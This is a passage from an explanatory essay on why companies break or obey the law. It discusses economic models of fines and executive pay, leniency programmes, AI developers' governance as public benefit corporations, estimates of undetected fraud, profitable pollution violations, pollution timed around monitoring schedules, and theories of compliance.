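Because of the square roots, each additional unit of an activity adds less profit than the one before. The harm to the public is 15√x_h. These numbers are illustrative and have no units. The company sets the manager's share of the profit, and the manager chooses how much of each activity to do. His effort costs him 0.01 per unit of activity.

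Without a fine, profit is highest when the company puts 0.64 of its resources into the beneficial activity and 0.36 into the harmful one. It then earns 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, compared with 4 if it avoids the harmful activity. The misconduct causes harm of 15 × 0.6 = 9, nine times the extra profit. A manager works until his share of the next bit of profit is no longer worth the effort, and a 0.4% share is just enough to make him use all the resources.

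If the government imposes a variable fine of 0.4√x_h, the 3 in the formula becomes 2.6. The manager does less of the harmful activity because it now pays him less. If his share stays at 0.4%, harm falls to 7.65 (the figure Admati and colleagues report, though their equations give 7.80). But about a tenth of the company's resources then go unused, which costs the shareholders money. So they raise his share to 0.42%, he uses the idle resources in both activities, and harm rises to 8.17.

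| Case | Manager's share | Beneficial activity | Harmful activity | Total profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct unprofitable | 0.50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| No fine | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Fine of 0.4, same share | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 4.53 | 7.65 |
| Fine of 0.4, higher share | 0.42% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.77 | 8.17 |

The pay rise undoes about a third of the fine's effect. This can happen even if nobody on the board wants misconduct, because the board can raise pay simply to get the manager working harder again. The fine still does some good, since 8.17 is less than 9, but misconduct stops only when the fine takes the whole 3. In the model, the authorities catch every violation. If they caught fewer, the fine would have to be larger, as in Becker's rule.

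### Why a stricter limit can backfire

Many fines are a flat sum charged whenever an activity exceeds a limit. Suppose the fine for exceeding a limit on the company's harmful activity is 0.25. The company can ignore the limit, keep the activity at 0.36 and earn 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, or it can stay exactly at the limit and pay no fine. The profit formula shows which option earns more for any given limit.

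| Threshold | Profit if it stays at the threshold | Profit if it pays the fine | Choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.92 | 4.75 | Obey | 6.71 |
| 0.11 | 4.77 | 4.75 | Obey | 4.97 |
| 0.10 | 4.74 | 4.75 | Pay | 9.00 |
| 0.05 | 4.57 | 4.75 | Pay | 9.00 |

Tightening the limit from 0.20 to 0.11 reduces harm. At a limit just above 0.10, obeying costs the company exactly as much as the fine. If the limit is any lower, the company pays the fine and then has no reason to restrain itself, so the harmful activity returns to 0.36. A complete ban on the harmful activity would cost the company 1, so a flat fine has to exceed 1 to enforce it. Tightening a rule without raising the penalty may therefore lead to more fines and more harm.

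Basing the fine on the harm done has a similar weakness. It gives a company a reason to make its misconduct less harmful, but the lower fine per unit also makes the misconduct more profitable, so the company does more of it. In one example, misconduct becomes 20% less harmful per unit, but the company does so much more of it that total harm rises from about 2.8 to 3.4. A fine high enough to make the activity unprofitable would avoid all of these problems.

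### Fining the manager

A manager who receives 0.4% of the profit bears 0.4% of a fine on the company but all of a fine on himself, so even a small personal fine can have a large effect. Suppose the manager must pay 0.04, twice his normal pay, if the harmful activity exceeds 0.05. To make breaking the rule worth his while, the company would have to raise his share from 0.4% to almost 9.3%, which would cost the shareholders 0.44. Staying within the limit costs the company 0.43, so it prefers to obey. A fine of 0.25 on the company would not have been enough to make it obey.

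It is cheaper for the company to promise to pay the manager's fine. He then behaves as if there were no fine, and the shareholders lose only 0.04. Admati and colleagues note that such promises, called indemnification, are a standard part of executive contracts. Alphabet's agreements with its directors and executives cover them as far as Delaware law permits. Volkswagen, which had fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, paid €9 million to settle criminal charges of market manipulation against two executives.

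These promises also protect honest managers from groundless lawsuits, and banning them would make it harder to recruit directors for risky businesses. Admati and colleagues conclude that criminal liability for leaders may be the most powerful deterrent, though they add that prosecutors rarely win such cases.

### Should a company that confesses pay less?

Prosecutors often can't find corporate crime without the company's help, so they offer leniency in return. Under a policy that the US Justice Department revised in May 2025, companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate and put things right can avoid charges altogether. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have since gone further for financial crimes. Under their programme, a company that reports and cooperates faces no prosecution, no financial penalty and no outside monitor, even if the press has already exposed the misconduct. Admati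 and colleagues describe the programme in *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, a summary of their work for the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

One reason to punish companies for their employees' crimes is that a company can watch, reward and dismiss its staff more cheaply than the state can. The judge and economist Richard Posner also observed that if shareholders lost nothing from a manager's crimes, they would have every incentive to hire managers willing to commit them. The argument for leniency is that punishing a company for every crime it uncovers discourages it from looking for them.

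Suppose the authorities would discover an employee's bribery one time in ten and fine the company $10 million, an expected penalty of $1 million. An internal audit that raised the chance to one in two would raise the expected penalty to $5 million. Unless the audit prevents a great deal of bribery, the company is better off without it. Reducing the fine to $2 million for companies that audit and report would bring the expected penalty back to $1 million. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman favoured a similar approach, in which the company stays liable for its employees' crimes but pays less if it monitored them, reported what it found and cooperated. The audit also deters the employee, who might otherwise expect to get away with bribery.

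Admati and colleagues reply that a discount on the fine also makes the crime cheaper. They extend their model over many periods, with a 40% chance of detection in each, and let the company adopt a compliance programme that raises this chance in return for a lower fine. With a fine of 2√x_h, the company chooses a programme that raises the chance of detection to 60% and earns a 40% discount. The misconduct then lasts 1.7 periods on average instead of 2.5, but the company does almost three times as much of it in each period. Expected harm rises from 7.12 to 8.66. If the government required the same programme and gave no discount, harm would fall to 5.12.

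When the fine is half as large, the same discount reduces harm from 13.13 to 10.85. Discounts for confessing follow a similar pattern. With the larger fine, a 50% discount leads the company to offend for two periods and then report itself, which raises harm from 7.91 to 9.22. A 90% discount raises it to 11.64. In these examples, leniency helps a little where fines are very low, but raising the fines would help more. Leniency never reduces the harm from a one-off violation, because nobody can cut it short.

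The two sides mostly describe different crimes. Arlen and Kraakman's argument is strongest when an employee commits a crime the company would like to stop, while the model covers crimes the company wants to commit. Leniency is safe even for these crimes if the discounted penalty still takes away the whole gain. In the model, a 40% discount cuts a fine of 5√x_h to 3√x_h, and the company still does nothing harmful. The Manhattan programme requires companies to make reasonable efforts to compensate victims, but a company that keeps any of its gain still profits.

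Boeing received credit for cooperation when it settled a criminal charge over the 737 MAX in 2021. It helped prosecutors build a case against one of its former test pilots, whom a jury acquitted in under two hours. Prosecutors later found that Boeing had broken the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but in 2025 the Justice Department dropped the charge in favour of another agreement.

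### How far to trust the model

The direction of these results depends on a few assumptions. Admati and colleagues assume that penalties are too low to make misconduct unprofitable, so their model can't show that real penalties are too low. They also assume that the company knows what its misconduct earns and adjusts the manager's pay precisely. Real boards change pay once a year or less, often by copying other companies, and would hardly notice the difference between 0.40% and 0.42%. The fixed-fine result doesn't depend on such precise adjustments, because a company only has to compare two profits.

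The model also assumes that the manager has no conscience. Admati and colleagues answer that a company could overcome a manager's scruples with higher pay, or hire someone who has none. Higher pay works for Casoni's grey hats, but no amount would persuade a white hat, who may resign or go to the authorities. The model also leaves out the money that governments save when companies investigate themselves, which is a serious argument for leniency. It is most useful as a warning that the effect of a new penalty depends partly on how companies respond to it.

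### Public benefit corporations

Delaware law requires directors of public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The balancing requirement lets directors give up profit for safety. It also answers Friedman's complaint about executives who spend the owners' money on social causes, because the owners bought shares in a company that had announced the cause.

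The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation do much more for the public than it requires. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. They must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. People the company affects can't sue to enforce the balance, but shareholders can if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even if the shareholders win, the directors will usually owe no damages, because the statute doesn't treat a failure to balance as bad faith unless the company's charter does.

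A public benefit corporation has the same duty to obey the law as any other Delaware company, and its status doesn't restrict how it pays its managers. If it pays them in shares, they gain from a profitable violation, as the manager in Admati and colleagues' paper does.

OpenAI's other controls come from its history as a charity. Under the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained commitments before they let the change go ahead, so public officials have some power to enforce the mission. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. The foundation's supervision is weaker than its formal powers suggest,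 because its board and the company's had nearly the same members when the arrangement began.

Anthropic was never a charity, and no attorney general negotiated similar terms with it. Its trust can influence the company by choosing directors, and its founders can use their voting majority. Outside shareholders could sue over how the directors balance competing interests, but the directors could easily pass the legal test. These arrangements may well protect a cautious decision from impatient investors, but they give outsiders little means of forcing the company to make one.

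Oversight suits could in principle reach an AI developer's board, but by May 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). If the courts follow the second Boeing case, a board with a working safety committee would probably win, even after a serious accident. In a case about the investment company B. Riley, the Court of Chancery also held that directors must oversee their own company's compliance but need not detect wrongdoing at other companies, even ones in which theirs has a large financial stake (Sidley, *Caremark Claims Limited*, 2026).

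## How often do companies break the law, and how much of it is caught?

Courts and regulators can record only the violations that somebody detects. If they record 100 frauds, companies may have committed 110 or 1,000. If a regulator hires more inspectors, recorded violations may rise even as actual violations fall.

One solution is to inspect companies at random, as the US Labor Department did with the fast food restaurants in Stansbury's study. But random inspections cost money and work poorly for offences a company can hide in its accounts, so researchers have looked for other ways to estimate what the authorities miss.

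### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen exposed

Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest American accounting firms. In 2001 it audited the published accounts of about a fifth of the large companies listed on US stock markets, including Enron, whose fraud came to light late that year. The scandal put Andersen out of business, and its clients had to find new auditors.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used Arthur Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients came under far more scrutiny than other companies, because their new auditors and their own staff were afraid of missing another Enron, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) hoped to find one. Nobody had expected the collapse, so companies already committing fraud could not have planned for it.

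The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other US companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

Suppose there are 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies, and 100 companies in each group are committing fraud. The extra scrutiny exposes all 100 among the former Andersen clients, while the usual checks expose 33 among the others. A researcher sees only the 100 and the 33. But if fraud was equally common in both groups, the second group must also have had 100 frauds, so the usual checks find about a third.

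Dividing the rate of detected fraud by this detection rate gives an estimate of all fraud. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud (misleading investors about something important) that later came to light. If those were a third of the total, about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 0.24 to 0.45, which puts the share of companies between 7% and 14%.

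One of the calculation's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The figures are consistent with this, even though Enron was a client. Over 1998–2000, before the collapse, 7.0% of Andersen's clients committed a securities fraud that later came to light, compared with 8.5% of other companies. In 2004–2006, after the attention had faded, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

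The other assumption is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients. It almost certainly missed some, which makes the estimate of fraud too low. If the 100 exposed frauds were only 80% of the real number, each group would have had 125, and the usual checks would have found 33 of 125, or 26%. So the usual checks find at most one-third of frauds, and the 10% estimate of fraud is a minimum.

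### How solid is the 10%?

Dyck and colleagues calculated detection rates for four kinds of misconduct, and the rates differ a good deal. The last column of the table uses their preferred rate of 0.33 for all four.

| Kind of misconduct | Companies whose misconduct later came to light, average year | Detection rate for this kind | Estimated share of companies, using that rate | Estimated share, using 0.33 |
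|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 0.8% | 0.29 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 2.6% | 0.52 | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| All securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 3.4% | 0.47 | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Accounts later corrected, apart from clerical errors | 13.5% | 0.34 | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The 10% figure combines the number of shareholder lawsuits with a detection rate for frauds and errors that auditors are good at finding. The lawsuits' own detection rate relies on new auditors uncovering misconduct, and they would probably miss some of the conduct behind the lawsuits. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Missing such cases makes detection look better than it is. The choice of rate is reasonable, but using the lawsuits' own rate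 would give 7% instead of 10%.

Some of the rates also depend on very few cases. Auditors helped to expose only 21 of the frauds, and leaving out communications and transport companies raises the detection rate based on those cases from 0.29 to 0.59. The rate for corrected accounts, which comes from 168 cases, stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the researchers leave out.

The frauds are also only alleged. The researchers excluded lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, to remove frivolous ones. But the remaining cases settled before a verdict, so no court established that anyone intended to deceive. The researchers do not conclude that 41% of large companies seriously misreported their accounts, since many of the corrections may have been minor.

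The period was also unusual because it included the stock market boom of the late 1990s and the bust that followed. The estimated share of companies committing securities fraud fell from 14.6% in 2000–2001 to 7.0% at the end of the period. Congress tightened auditing rules in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though the study can't show whether that reduced fraud. However, most other estimates for these years are higher. A survey of 169 chief financial officers put the share of companies that misrepresent their performance at 18%, and several statistical models give estimates between 10% and 18%.

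Securities fraud usually hurts the company's own shareholders. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a company loses about 25% of its market value when a fraud is revealed. Much of this fraud is therefore more like Enron's than like the factory's dumping in the river. But in about a third of the securities cases in the researchers' earlier data, the company's offence was failing to tell investors about some other violation, as at Sotheby's. These cases provide a little evidence about lawbreaking that made money for shareholders until someone discovered it.

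### Fines that leave a profit

A company can be caught breaking the law and still profit from it. Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* tested this for the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) policy is that penalties should at least remove any significant economic benefit of breaking the law. Atkinson used the EPA's method to estimate that benefit in 845 civil court cases against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of pollution.

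The benefit comes mostly from delay, because a company that must eventually install a filter still gains by installing it late. Suppose a plant spent $1 million in 2010 on equipment it should have installed in 2000. The EPA would calculate the benefit as follows.

1. Construction costs were lower in 2000, so complying on time would have cost about $708,000.
2. At the average return that companies earned for their investors, a company that put aside about $426,000 in 2000 would have had $1 million by 2010.
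3. The company that delayed therefore had the difference, about $282,000, to use as it liked.
4. Invested at the same return, that grew to about $662,000 by 2010.

A penalty of less than $662,000 leaves the company better off than if it had obeyed the law.

In 2015 the copper company ASARCO settled a case over its smelter in Hayden, Arizona. It agreed to spend an estimated $150 million on complying with the rules, and paid a $4.5 million penalty plus $9 million for local projects such as paving a road. Atkinson estimates that ASARCO had gained $32.6 million by delaying compliance, about $19 million more than it paid for the penalty and projects. The law would have allowed a penalty of about $139 million.

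Across all the cases, 36% of the violations were profitable even after the penalty. The companies paid $961 million in total and gained $4.15 billion, so penalties would have had to be 4.3 times as large to remove the gain. (In a shorter summary of the study, Atkinson says at least five times.) Most of the gap between gains and penalties came from large violations. Companies usually lost money on small violations but profited from almost every large one. Among the quarter of cases that were most expensive to put right, the typical gain was 6.3 times the penalty, and among the top 5% it was 16.7 times.

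The EPA could have asked for more in every profitable case. Atkinson thinks it most likely didn't because it has limited resources and wants the pollution to stop. A company facing a large fine is more likely to fight in court while its plant keeps polluting. Settling a profitable case cut sulphur dioxide emissions by an average of 15,409 tons a year, which may be worth far more to the public than a bigger fine. But a company that expects the EPA to settle cheaply has less reason to comply before it is sued.

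These are profits from violations that were caught. A company deciding whether to comply also has a chance of never being caught, so more than 36% of these violations would have looked profitable in advance. Atkinson gives the example of the chemical company DuPont, whose toxic emissions proved unprofitable once it had paid for them. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales calculated that the emissions had still been a sensible gamble at the outset if DuPont thought its chance of being caught was below 19%.

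The 36% is a share of court cases. It doesn't measure how many plants break the law, because the data leave out the plants that obeyed and those that broke the law without being caught. They also leave out the smaller cases that the EPA settles with administrative fines, which make up most of its fines.

The estimates of the gain are probably too low, because Atkinson had no record of when each violation began or ended. He measured from the date the EPA referred the case to the Justice Department to the date of the court complaint, an average of 2.7 years. ASARCO's violation lasted from 2005 to 2019, and its true gain may have been as high as $185 million. The gains could also be overestimated, because the EPA estimates the cost of compliance in consultation with the company. But those cost estimates would have to be about five times too high before the violations stopped being profitable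 overall.

The study also doesn't establish why companies broke the law. ASARCO had claimed that its smelter was a minor source of pollution, so the rule did not apply to it, and the EPA rejected this claim only after an investigation in 2011. Some companies in the data may have made an honest mistake, although a company that earns millions of dollars from a mistake has little reason to check for others.

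### Cleaner air on the days that count

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, measured pollution on days when the regulator did not. The EPA limits fine particles in outdoor air, and counties have to stay within the limit. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets some sites sample only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year instead of $41,000. For years it published the sampling schedule in advance.

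NASA satellites also pass over on the other days. Zou used 13 years of satellite data on the air around 1,193 of these sites and found that it was 1.6% dirtier on days without monitoring. This is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation. Zou's other comparisons support this. There was no such gap around sites that took samples every day. When officials shut down a site, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days. This suggests that someone had been reducing pollution on those days, not just moving it to other days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

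Local governments have a strong motive to cheat too, so factories may not be responsible. The EPA applies the limit to a county's air as a whole. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits, and the state can lose federal money for roads. A single factory in a county with many polluters can't change the reading much, and it doesn't usually have last month's data, while local air agencies do.

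Zou found direct evidence that some local governments respond to the monitoring schedule. Many cities issue public warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. These warnings have some effect (one in the San Francisco area reduces traffic by 3% to 3.5%). In data covering 2004 to 2013, governments were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitoring day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, so warnings can't explain the whole gap.

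The evidence about companies is more indirect. Large gaps were more common in counties where many people work in wood-product factories. These factories run at about 60% of capacity on average, so they could reschedule production fairly easily, unlike coal power plants, which usually run around the clock. Zou didn't observe any factory doing this, and one that did might still be obeying the law if it stayed within its permit every day. The study is good evidence that polluting responds to monitoring, but it doesn't measure how many violations occurred.

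### The Inspector General's check

*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the agency's independent Office of Inspector General, looked for the same pattern in later years, using estimates of daily pollution around 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on days without sampling at sites that sample every third day, and about 4% higher at daily sites when their monitors were not running. The result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive. Zou, by contrast, found a clear gap at six-day sites and no significant one at three-day sites.

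The auditors then tested sites one at a time. Of 423 sites that don't operate every day, 151 (36%) had significantly worse air when they were off, and 17 had significantly better air. At daily sites the numbers were 22 and 24, so there was no pattern. Across both groups, 173 sites had worse air on days off, and for 31 of them, adding the missing pollution would push the area over the legal limit.

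The EPA Office of Inspector General says companies could use the public calendar to time their emissions, and state or local agencies could schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air. It doesn't attribute the gaps to malice at any particular site. EPA auditors would be unlikely to notice if an agency timed its maintenance this way. When they examined the San Francisco Bay Area's agency in 2024, they looked closely at about 20 data points, out of an estimated 446,000 for fine particles alone.

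The report's only company example is from Texas, where the state's environmental agency gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes. The company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor recorded less pollution. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access but withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

These results are weaker evidence than Zou's. The pollution estimates come from a model that draws partly on ground monitors, so they are not a fully independent check. The auditors didn't exclude wildfires or control for other influences on the air. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the auditors. It did stop publishing the calendar in December 2024 and agreed to develop a tool for spotting suspicious sites.

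### Most companies, most of the time

Only the Andersen study estimates how many companies break a law, and it implies that about nine in ten large companies are not committing securities fraud in a given year. The share that commits it at some point is larger. Detected frauds lasted about two years on average, so if 10% of companies are committing fraud at any time, about 5% start each year. Over ten years, up to half of large companies could commit fraud if none did it twice. The real figure must be lower because some companies are repeat offenders.

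The sceptics are right that companies break the law more when they are less likely to be caught and have more to gain. Pollution falls when monitors are on, and falls most where a bad reading would be expensive. Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that companies start more frauds during booms, when investors watch less closely and managers gain more from cheating. Atkinson's results suggest that fines are least effective against the largest violations, which are the most profitable.

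But if companies obeyed the law only when it was profitable, they would break it far more often than these figures indicate. Most of the fast food restaurants in Stansbury's study complied with the minimum wage despite the low chance of being caught if they didn't, though some would have paid more than the minimum anyway to attract staff.

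## Why do many companies obey when the penalty is small?

Economists had already seen this pattern in pollution control. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, observed that American regulators seldom inspected polluting plants and seldom fined the violators they found. Yet the plants were "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". By Becker's rule, most of them should have been breaking the rules. Other economists named this the Harrington paradox, and some began treating it as an established fact about companies.

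### How a small fine can threaten a larger one

Harrington's own explanation was that a company considers later penalties as well as the next fine. Suppose a regulator puts companies in either an ordinary group, with few inspections and small fines, or a watched group, with frequent inspections and heavy fines. A company in the ordinary group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the watched group, and can return only after an inspector has found it complying. A first offence can therefore lead to more inspections and heavier fines for later offences, in addition to the small fine.

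*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested a version of this scheme on students.

| | Ordinary group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50 | $300 |
| Expected penalty for cheating | $10 | $150 |
| Cost of complying | $200 | $200 |

Complying costs more than the expected penalty in both groups, so a company that considered only the current period would never comply. Suppose the regulator releases 90% of the watched companies that inspectors find complying, and that a company values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. A company that keeps cheating never leaves the watched group, so it expects to pay $150 a period forever, which is equivalent to paying $150/(1 − 0.9), or $1,500, today.

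It could instead comply while in the watched group and go back to cheating after its release. Let W be the expected cost of this plan for a company now in the watched group, and O the cost for one now in the ordinary group:

W = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45 × O + 0.55 × W)

O = 10 + 0.9 × (0.20 × W + 0.80 × O)

The 0.45 is the 50% chance of an inspection times the 90% chance of release. The solution is W = $877 and O = $599. Complying in the watched group costs a company $50 a period more than the expected fine, but staying in that group would cost it much more.

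A company that follows this plan complies only about 31% of the time, because it cheats whenever it is in the ordinary group. The regulator could keep it in the watched group for longer by releasing fewer companies, but if the release rate fell below about 22%, the company would cheat there too. At a release rate of about 22%, it complies about 64% of the time, the most the regulator can achieve by changing the release rate alone. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, showed that the scheme offers no advantage if the goal is full compliance. A company that complies in both groups pays $200 in either one, so being moved to the watched group is no penalty.

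The students behaved roughly as Harrington's theory predicts, but the gap between the groups was smaller. In this version, they complied 63% of the time in the watched group and 11% in the ordinary group. Someone who calculated perfectly would have complied 100% of the time in the watched group and 0% in the ordinary group.

The EPA runs a scheme of this kind for air pollution, in which the worst offenders become "high priority violators". Blundell found in *When Threats Become Credible* (2019) that these plants had 1.12 inspections a quarter on average, against 0.27 for other violators and 0.2 for plants in compliance. Their fines averaged $5,941 per inspection, compared with $302 for other violators. In 2012 the EPA told Florida that its penalties for priority violators were too low, and the state raised them while changing little for other plants. Florida's plants then cut their emissions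 of harmful pollutants by about 31% relative to plants in nearby states. Compliance improved most among plants that were already in trouble, including violators without priority status, which now had more reason to avoid it.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that the damage from pollution would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines. In the 2018 working paper, they also found that priority status itself hurts a plant as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, on top of the extra fines and inspections. They suggest that the status may damage the plant's reputation and its relations with the surrounding community. This helps with Friesen's difficulty, because a company that would comply in either group still has something to lose by entering the watched group.

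### Is there really a paradox?

Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, doubted that there was much to explain. Their Norwegian data partly fit Harrington's description, but violations were common. Firms that had to file annual environmental reports went about 27 months between inspections on average (15 months for the most hazardous), the pollution authority considered prosecution after only 3% of its inspections, and serious violations seldom lasted. From 1997, when the authority began recording violations, inspectors found at least one in 79% of their visits, and by 2002 they had found one at 93% of the firms they had inspected. They found major violations in 12% of inspections.

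The authority usually responded to a violation with a letter telling the firm what to put right and by when. Firms that complied normally faced no further action, but those that ignored the letter risked prosecution, and nearly every formal accusation ended in a criminal penalty. In 2001 a manufacturer paid more than €500,000 for releasing mercury into a fjord, and the maximum prison sentence was 15 years. Under this policy, a profit-maximising firm would tolerate minor lapses until an inspector complained but avoid serious, lasting violations, which is roughly how firms behaved.

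Inspectors could also have a good chance of detecting violations even when they visited rarely. Norwegian inspectors mostly checked equipment and internal routines, and could spend several days at a plant. An inspector who comes every other year will almost never catch somebody pouring chemicals into a river for five minutes a month, but will probably notice a broken filter.

Fines are rare when a threat is so credible that nobody tests it, but they are also rare when there is no threat. Nyborg and Telle's figures on repeat offending don't quite settle which is the case. Of the firms whose annual self-report revealed serious violations, 13% had serious violations again in the next report, about the same as the 14% among all reports. We would see this pattern if firms took the warning letter seriously, but also if violations were accidents that strike firms at random.

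Nyborg and Telle also traced the paradox back through the literature and found that many papers citing it relied on Harrington. He had drawn on American studies from around 1980, and one of his sources contained evidence of widespread violations. Other research on the US and Britain confirmed that enforcement was lax but did not show that compliance was high. Heyes (1998) notes that an official compliance rate of 70% only means that inspectors have not established a violation at 70% of firms. In the journal version of their paper, *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), Nyborg and Telle describe unexpectedly high compliance as "a hypothesis rather than an established fact".

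Regulators that seem lax may sometimes be bargaining. In *Regulatory dealing* (1999), the economists Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman suggest that a regulator may tolerate violations in some places to obtain better compliance in others. Someone who counted only the ignored violations would wrongly conclude that the regulator had no influence.

### Mills that pollute less than they may

Some companies do better than the law requires, which is harder to explain by fear of fines. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied data from 1990 to 2004 on 251 large American pulp and paper mills. On average, the mills discharged 38% of the oxygen-demanding waste and 31% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed, and in a typical month about 1% of mills exceeded a limit.

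Over the whole period, state agencies imposed only 39 fines for these violations, averaging $32,700. The mills exceeded their limits in about 590 plant-months, so they paid on average a little over $2,100 in fines for each month of violation, which is hardly enough to persuade a mill to run a biological treatment plant.

Yet a fine on one mill led the other mills in the state to cut their discharges of oxygen-demanding waste by about 6% and of solids by about 8% in the following year. Even mills well below their limits made cuts. One reason is that discharges vary with the weather, the health of the bacteria that treat the waste and staff mistakes. About half of the violations for oxygen-demanding waste came from mills that usually discharged less than half of their limit. So a mill that wants to avoid fines needs a safety margin, and a larger one when the regulator seems tougher. Another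 reason is that the same treatment removes both pollutants, so a mill at risk of violating one limit cuts both.

So some of what looks like corporate virtue is insurance. But a fine on a neighbour lowered discharges by only about 2.4% of the limit, while the average mill was more than 60% below it. Shimshack and Ward did not try to explain that gap. Enforcement could still explain much of it, because their method measures the effect of one more fine, and every mill already knew the state could impose one. Mills in 15 of the 28 states received no fines of this kind during the period, perhaps because regulators there had little to punish, and they had fewer violations per mill than those in the other 13. Whatever the reason, these mills did not need to see a neighbour fined in order to comply.

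### Obeying for reasons other than the fine

The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* is the best-known study of legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience. In 1984, Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and he interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate said they broke the law less often. Fear of being caught had a much smaller effect. People's views of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, even when the result went against them.

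The interviews relied on people's own accounts, and most of the offences would have gained them little. A company, by contrast, may gain millions by breaking the law, and a manager who respects the regulator may still be swayed by a bonus or by colleagues who don't respect it. Plants whose managers think environmental inspectors treat them fairly do not reliably comply better. Legitimacy probably matters most for the cheap, routine duties that make up most of a compliance department's work, and less when obeying would mean giving up a product line.

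The expressive effect of law is its influence through signalling what is right or expected. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a law can change behaviour by changing social norms. A ban on smoking in restaurants works with hardly any policing because other diners feel entitled to object. Richard McAdams, another legal scholar, described a mechanism that doesn't depend on moral feeling. Two drivers approaching a crossroads both want to avoid a crash, and a sign telling one of them to give way settles who goes first. Each driver obeys because the other expects it. Companies follow many technical standards for this reason. This mechanism doesn't prevent waste dumping, though, because a factory does better by dumping whether or not its rivals do.

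The economists leave out what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he contrasted an observer who notices that cars usually stop at red lights with a driver who treats the red light as a reason to stop. The driver takes the internal point of view, using the rule to guide his own conduct and to criticise other people's. A theory based only on the probability of punishment describes law as the observer sees it.

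Hart thought a legal system could survive if its officials took this view, even if many citizens obeyed only to avoid trouble. Companies are often divided in the same way. A safety engineer may regard the emissions limit as settling the question, while someone in finance weighs the fine by the chance of being caught. Which of them decides depends on the company. Zou's satellite data showed that the air was dirtier on days without monitoring, which suggests that some polluters, or the officials responsible for them, consider the monitoring schedule as well as the rule.

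### Customers and neighbours

A company may also obey because it fears how other people will react if they find out it broke the law. The company is still weighing consequences, but the state doesn't set them. Shimshack and Ward cite research showing that larger firms with more public contact were more likely to join a voluntary EPA programme for reducing toxic emissions, and that the character of the surrounding community affects how much a plant pollutes.

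Reputation deters misconduct best when the victims do business with the company. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied how the share prices of British firms responded when financial regulators announced penalties. Firms that had harmed customers or investors lost far more in market value than the fine. When the misconduct had harmed third parties, share prices did not fall. Depositors can leave a bank that cheats them, but people downstream of a factory have no business to take elsewhere. Reputation therefore helps explain why consumer brands obey the law, but it explains little about why factories obey pollution rules, except where neighbours can block a permit or otherwise obstruct a plant's operations.

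### A fine that made things worse

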